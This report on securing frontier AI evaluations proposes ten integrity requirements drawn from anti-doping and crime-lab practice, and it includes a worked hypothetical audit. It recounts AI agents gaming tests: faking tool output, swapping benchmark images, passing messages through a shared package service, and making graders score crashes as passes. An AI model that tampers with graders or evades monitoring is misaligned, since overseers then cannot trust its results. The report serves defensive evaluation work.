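Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, state how far outside evaluators took part, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require an independent audit or set a standard for evaluators' logs. New York City does require independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its definition of independence covers only the principal score.

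Britain has no AI statute that covers frontier testing. AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, as Country News reports. A government risk toolkit from September 2026 recommends logging and independent testers for public-sector AI, but it relies on self-assessment and doesn't recommend tamper-evident logs.

Laws on computer misuse and data protection may also apply when a test reaches someone else's system. The Record found no public information on whether authorities had opened investigations into the summer's incidents.

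No body appears to accredit evaluators specifically for frontier AI testing. Brundage and colleagues called in January for such a programme and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. That certification covers how a company manages its AI work and doesn't establish that anyone can run a sound test of a frontier model.

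### Whether accreditation would come too early

Accreditation works best when experts agree on how to do the test, and they have not agreed on how to evaluate frontier models. Brundage and colleagues warn that standardisation could lock in immature practices. AISI's incident supports the warning, because the institute says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in frontier evaluations. An accreditor comparing AISI with its peers in June 2026 would probably have approved the arrangement that failed in July. Similarly, a scheme that approved SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have endorsed a grader that BenchJack later defeated on every task.

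Accreditation could also favour established firms. They can spread the cost of paperwork and assessments over many contracts, and a new scheme would probably draw its first assessors and criteria from them. If small evaluators dropped out, more developers would share the same few contractors, and one contractor's mistake would affect more results.

Supporters can reply that an accreditor could check whether an evaluator tests its network isolation, keeps complete records, discloses who pays it and reports incidents. The accreditor would not need to approve particular benchmarks, and these requirements would remain useful as benchmarks change. Irregular's open connection was an ordinary configuration error. Even without a mature science of AI evaluation, an assessor could have asked how the company verified that its environments were sealed.

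Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered certifications with endorsements for particular specialties. A small firm could then qualify to run one kind of test without meeting every requirement for a full company audit, and a larger auditor could hire it as a subcontractor.

The case for accrediting basic conduct now is stronger than the case for accrediting test methods. But a certificate would not be enough, since accredited crime laboratories failed for years to stop analysts who falsified data. An accreditor that only read Irregular's written procedures could have made the same mistake as Irregular's customers, who believed the description of the network without testing it.

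## Integrity requirements for an AI evaluation pipeline

The ten requirements proposed below combine lessons from the AI evaluation failures of 2025 and 2026 with practices from anti-doping and crime laboratories. No standards body has adopted the full set, and nobody has yet tried it on a real evaluation.

Official guidance already covers some of these requirements, mainly in two texts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) came from the centre's review of its own logs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft that CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment until March 31, 2026. The last column of the table shows whether either text covers each requirement.

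| Requirement | Laboratory counterpart | Failure it answers | Test of compliance | Official guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seal the versions of the model, tasks and grader | Numbered bottles with tamper-evident seals | Agents replaced a trusted benchmark image in a cache | An outsider hashes the files used and compares the result with a value published before the run | Partly |
| 2. Keep the grader outside the agent's reach | Athletes take no part in the analysis | Submissions to SWE-bench could fake the test results | An agent that has read the grader's code and tries to cheat gets no passes | Partly |
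| 3. Record events outside the sandbox | The collection officer measures the urine and fills in the form | Agents faked tool output in their transcripts | A tester fakes some output, and the outside record contradicts it | No |
| 4. Share no writable services between runs | Laboratories may not discuss blind samples before reporting | Agents turned a package service into a message board | A tester leaves a file in one run and can't find it from another | Partly |
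| 5. Count failures as failures | A positive A sample doesn't count if the B sample fails to confirm it | Benchmarks recorded crashed graders as passes | A tester crashes the grader and checks the recorded result | Only for rule-breaking |
| 6. Keep independent copies of the logs | The whistleblower's copy of the Moscow database | An intruder could rewrite the only copy | A tester alters an entry, and staff find and restore it from the outside copy | No |
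| 7. Retain material for a second test | The frozen B sample | Someone finds a flaw after the report appears | A person who didn't run the test regrades old runs from the stored files | Partly |
| 8. Use blind control tasks | Blind and double-blind samples | Reviewers miss tampering | The evaluator counts how many planted cases the reviewers find | Partly |
| 9. Give someone authority to stop a run | Staff halt the B test if observers won't sign for the seal | OpenAI's evaluation continued after the June 27 alert | An unannounced drill measures how long a stop takes | No |
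| 10. Fix a rule for voiding results | The anti-doping Code's rules on departures from the standards | An evaluator could choose the treatment after seeing the scores | Two people apply the rule to the same invented cases and reach the same decisions | Partly |

### Preparing the model, tasks and grader

The evaluator holds the task and grader files, so it can easily seal them by publishing a hash. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model. The Network doesn't ask them to publish hashes, so outsiders have to trust that the evaluator used the recorded versions.

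Sealing the model is harder because an evaluator often reaches it through a provider's servers and can't hash its weights. The network warns that a provider may serve a compressed or misconfigured version, and suggests comparing a few results with published scores. This comparison would expose a badly degraded model but probably not a slightly different one. For stronger evidence, the developer would have to publish a hash of the weights and provide an attestation that the server was running them.

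The seal should also cover permissions such as internet access. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify this setting. CAISI had been running the benchmark online and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it offline.

Evaluators must keep the tasks hidden as well as unchanged. In July, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, launched a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). Evaluators without such a facility can at least follow the network's advice to adjust prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another.

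Separating the grader from the agent blocks most of the recorded ways to reach the grader's files, but the grader still has to open what the agent sends. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found graders in the BenchShield corpus that ran code hidden in an agent's data file when they loaded it. A grader should therefore accept only declared files in a simple format. Wang and colleagues also recommend in their checklist that the evaluator confirm the grading scripts are intact immediately before they run.

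### Watching and stopping the runs

Recorders outside the sandbox should log programs, network connections, and what reached the grader. Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks' ordinary records almost never linked an attempted exploit to the score.

The evidence for banning shared writable services comes mainly from July 2026. Fresh environments would not have stopped any of the attacks in the BenchShield corpus, but single agents carried out most of those attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents left things for one another. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first wrote a file to the package service on April 20, which was 76 days before the company took the service offline.

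The requirement applies to graders too. Wang and colleagues showed that one submission to AgentBench could change the process that compared answers so that every later task passed. Each run therefore needs a new grading process and a read-only or disposable copy of the packages. Staff should quarantine anything a run leaves behind, because even discarded files can contain working credentials.

An evaluator could adopt OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. It could also name one person who can stop the run and another, outside the test team, who must approve a restart. OpenAI is also adding decoys that trigger an alert when an agent accesses them, and automated probes that test whether its controls still work. OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes can together create a security gap, so passing a security test once is not enough.

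### Grading, keeping and checking the results

A grader crash must never count as a pass, and the evaluator must not quietly drop the task from the total. This rule can stop attacks that began in other ways. In the BenchShield corpus, untrusted score sources and failures accepted as passes were the first step in only 5 attack chains but the last step in 77.

Some crashes are the evaluator's fault, and counting them as failures makes the model look weaker than it is. The evaluator can rerun a crashed test if records outside the sandbox confirm that the crash had a cause listed in advance, such as a power cut. It should report crashes separately so that readers worried about a dangerous ability know how many could have been passes.

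The evaluator should keep the submissions, grader inputs, container images and outside records, with a copy at another organisation. BenchShield stores such evidence in a sealed bundle for each run. Its structural checks use only the bundle, so evaluators can apply improved checks to an old run without rerunning the agent. According to CAISI, public logs of SWE-bench runs let outsiders later assess how much a loophole in the version history had affected the leaderboard.

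A solvable task with a harmless decoy is a safer control than an impossible task. Any pass on an impossible task would be false, but such tasks were part of the reason OpenAI's agents turned to the message board. Evaluators probably have some impossible tasks already, since OpenAI says that faults and misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every training problem has the intended solution. To test the reviewers, the evaluator can add old transcripts that contain known tampering to their queue, as Houston's crime laboratory mixes mock cases into its analysts' work.

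The voiding rule must cover cheating and gaps in the records. CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating when they are rare, and having an automated judge mark them as failures when they are common. The evaluator should choose between these approaches before seeing any scores. The anti-doping rule adapts well to gaps in the records, so that a run is void if the gap could reasonably have changed its result, unless other evidence rules that out.

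### One evaluation from sealing to report

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a new model can pass 40% of a set of security tasks, and hires an outside evaluator to find out. All the figures here are invented.

The evaluator starts with 2,006 tasks. An agent that does nothing passes six of them, so the evaluator removes those six. A tester working inside the sandbox then tries to reach the internet, leave a file for another run and write to the results store. All three attempts fail. The evaluator publishes a hash that covers the remaining 2,000 tasks, the grader, the prompts, the time limits and the rules for crashes, cheating and missing records. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.

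The runs begin on Monday, one for each task. On Tuesday, an alert shows an agent probing the network gateway. The duty officer can't explain the activity within 30 minutes and pauses every run. Staff find that the gateway blocked all the attempts, and a manager outside the test team approves the restart.

On Wednesday the host recorder fails for 90 minutes while 60 runs are active. Gateway logs and saved grader inputs rule out interference in 41 of them. The evaluator voids the other 19, whether they passed or failed, and repeats them in fresh sandboxes.

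The final count is 760 passes, 1,216 ordinary failures and 24 crashes. Reviewers audit 150 random passes, along with 30 old transcripts that contain known tampering. They catch 27 of the 30 and find tampering in three of the 150. The sealed rules require a review of every pass after any confirmed case, and this review brings the number of tampered passes found to 16.

| Treatment | Passes | Score |
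|---|---|---|
| Tampered passes and crashes count as failures | 744 | 37.2% |
| Only crashes count as failures | 760 | 38.0% |
| Tampered passes and crashes both count as passes | 784 | 39.2% |

A buyer who wants to know what the model demonstrably did should use 37.2%. The developer needs to know what the model might be able to do, so 39.2% is more relevant to its safeguards. That figure is below the 40% threshold, but the ordinary margin of error is about 2.1 points either way, so the evaluator can't conclude that the model's ability is below the threshold.

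Repeating the 40 unresolved tasks in a repaired environment would narrow the range between the three scores but barely change the margin of error. The evaluator should therefore report that the test did not rule out the threshold. The evaluator should also report all three scores, the reviewers' catch rate, the reason for the pause, and the original results of the 19 voided runs.

### What an audit of 150 passes can find

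If agents tampered with 2% of the passes, each random draw has a 98% chance of picking an untampered one. The audit's 150 draws therefore have about a 95% chance of including at least one tampered pass (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.952).

This calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the auditor recognises every tampered run. The second assumption is unrealistic. When Bercovich and colleagues tested a GPT-5.4 judge on prompted hacks, it caught 82% when given the agents' reasoning and 44% without it. The table gives the chance that an audit of 150 passes would identify at least one tampered run at those catch rates.

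| Share of passes with tampering | Auditor catches all | Auditor catches 82% | Auditor catches 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |
| 2% | 95% | 92% | 73% |
| 0.2% | 26% | 22% | 12% |

At the judge's 5% false-alarm rate, 150 mostly honest passes would also produce seven or eight false alarms, which a person would have to check. The catch rates apply only to known kinds of tampering, and a larger sample won't help catch tampering that the auditor can't recognise.

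The draws aren't independent if the auditor picks whole batches to save time. Suppose 2,500 passes come from 50 batches of 50, and all 50 tampered passes are in one batch because the agents in that batch shared a discovery. An auditor who reads three complete batches still reads 150 passes, but has only a 6% chance of choosing the tampered batch (3 ÷ 50). Drawing 150 individual passes at random from the whole evaluation restores the 95% chance of finding at least one tampered pass. The exact chance is slightly higher because the auditor doesn't draw the same pass twice.

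An audit that samples only passes also can't detect an agent that recorded false failures. When a low score would let a developer avoid safeguards, the auditor should sample failures too.

### Where the laboratory comparison breaks down

An intact seal and a custody record largely protect a urine sample because it does nothing between collection and analysis. An AI agent may work for hours and change its surroundings throughout. A hash taken at the start still protects the tasks and grader, which should stay the same, but it doesn't cover what happens during the run. The outside recorders, the separate grader and the authority to stop the run are needed for that. Laboratory practice offers only loose parallels for these safeguards, and the stronger evidence comes from AI incidents and experiments.

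A retained copy of a model is in some ways more useful than an anti-doping B sample, because an evaluator can run it repeatedly, while testing uses up the sample. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model's outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers group requests. A single failed rerun therefore doesn't prove that the original pass was false, and only the stored records can show what the agent did the first time.

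Repeating an evaluation also depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so nobody outside the company can repeat that evaluation without its help.

Models can be copied, which is another reason to avoid services shared between evaluation runs. If one copy finds a working exploit, it can send it to the others through a shared service within minutes, whereas one doped sample in a drug test can't help the next one pass.

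Blind controls are less useful because a model may recognise them. The network warns that a model may know it is being tested without saying so. An agent that ignores a decoy may be honest or may have spotted the trap, so controls provide only weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere. They remain useful for measuring human reviewers and reviewer models from another family, because these reviewers have less reason to look for planted cases and no score of their own to protect.

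In sport, the saboteurs were people, and the authorities could ban them or withdraw a laboratory's accreditation. Those penalties don't apply to a model, which makes the voiding rule simpler because an evaluator can reject a run without accusing anyone of misconduct. But people can still corrupt an AI evaluation. Developers and paid evaluators may both benefit from a particular score, so an evaluation needs published hashes, outside copies of the logs and random audits for the same reason as in sport. These measures also help against an agent that gains control of the evaluator's systems.

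### Cost, realism, maximum ability and confidentiality

Many evaluators have small budgets, and the network's guidance leaves open which practices they should adopt first. The evidence suggests starting with a separate grader, strict handling of crashes, test runs with a do-nothing agent, and an outside copy of the latest log hash. All four are cheap to run once built. BenchShield's structural checks are also cheap, although Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators must first convert tasks to the format of the framework it runs on.

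Detailed review costs more. At BenchShield's $5 to $10 per run, auditing 150 passes would cost $750 to $1,500, and auditing all 760 passes in the hypothetical evaluation would cost $3,800 to $7,600. These figures exclude the cost of having people check the flags. The expense would be hard to justify for a weekly comparison of development versions, but it is small for a decision about releasing a frontier model.

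Isolation can also make a test less realistic. Programmers and security researchers use the internet, and CAISI found agents using it legitimately to install packages, read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. It now runs coding evaluations offline and lets agents in cyber evaluations install packages and visit approved sites. This is a reasonable compromise for most tasks, provided agents can't use the package service to pass messages or reach other sites. A test of open-ended web research needs broader internet access, which brings more risk, so its evaluator should review the runs more closely.

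The strongest objection to restrictions is that each one may hide some of a model's ability, when an evaluator looking for dangerous skills wants to see the most it can do. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up any further details of the vulnerability, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. In the new prompt, CAISI allows this, forbids looking up exploits, and tells models that causing the right effect by another method will count as a failure. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others.

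Clear rules won't remove the whole conflict. For a safety decision, the evaluator could run the tasks once under tight restrictions and once with more tools and time, and publish both scores. It would need to review passes from the second run more closely. If a model tampered with a task, the evaluator should close the route it used and run the task again. The extra tools should never give the model access to other organisations' systems. Measuring maximum ability in July 2026 did not require a shared package service that agents could write to.

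Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check, because transcripts may contain unpublished test answers, trade secrets or working attacks. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks or, where that is impossible, describing the test settings and the review method. An evaluator could choose a flattering subset. To prevent this, it can first publish a hash of all the transcripts and then let an outsider draw the sample at random. For dangerous material, a government institute could inspect the sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its findings.

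### Matching the requirements to the decision

Applying all ten requirements to every experiment would waste money. Three tiers would cover most uses:

| Use of the result | Requirements | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal comparisons | Recorded versions, a separate grader, strict handling of crashes | A do-nothing agent on each benchmark version; automatic checks on every run |
| Public rankings and purchases | Also published hashes, outside recording, independent log copies, retained material and a voiding rule | 150 random passes, or all of them if there are fewer |
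| Release decisions and safety thresholds | Also blind controls, outside witnesses for the logs and an evaluator from another organisation | Every pass and a random sample of failures |

A top-tier evaluation should score at least 2 for its auditor, its tools and its evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's three-score scale. The boundaries between tiers and the figure of 150 passes are both judgements. An evaluator who needs a 95% chance of finding tampering that affects 0.2% of passes would have to audit about 1,500 passes, even if its reviewers never missed a case.

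The table omits the ban on shared writable services and the authority to stop a run because both should depend on what the model can do, regardless of how its score is used. OpenAI describes the July evaluation as routine testing, and its agents had begun leaving messages during training, when there was no public result to protect. Any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws needs both safeguards, even in an experiment nobody plans to publish.

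A result can also move up a tier after the test, such as when a developer runs a benchmark for research and later cites the score in a release decision. The evaluator can then review the old transcripts more thoroughly, but it can't recover unrecorded events, and it is too late to publish a hash before the run. If a score might later support an important decision, the evaluator should seal the versions and keep outside records from the start.
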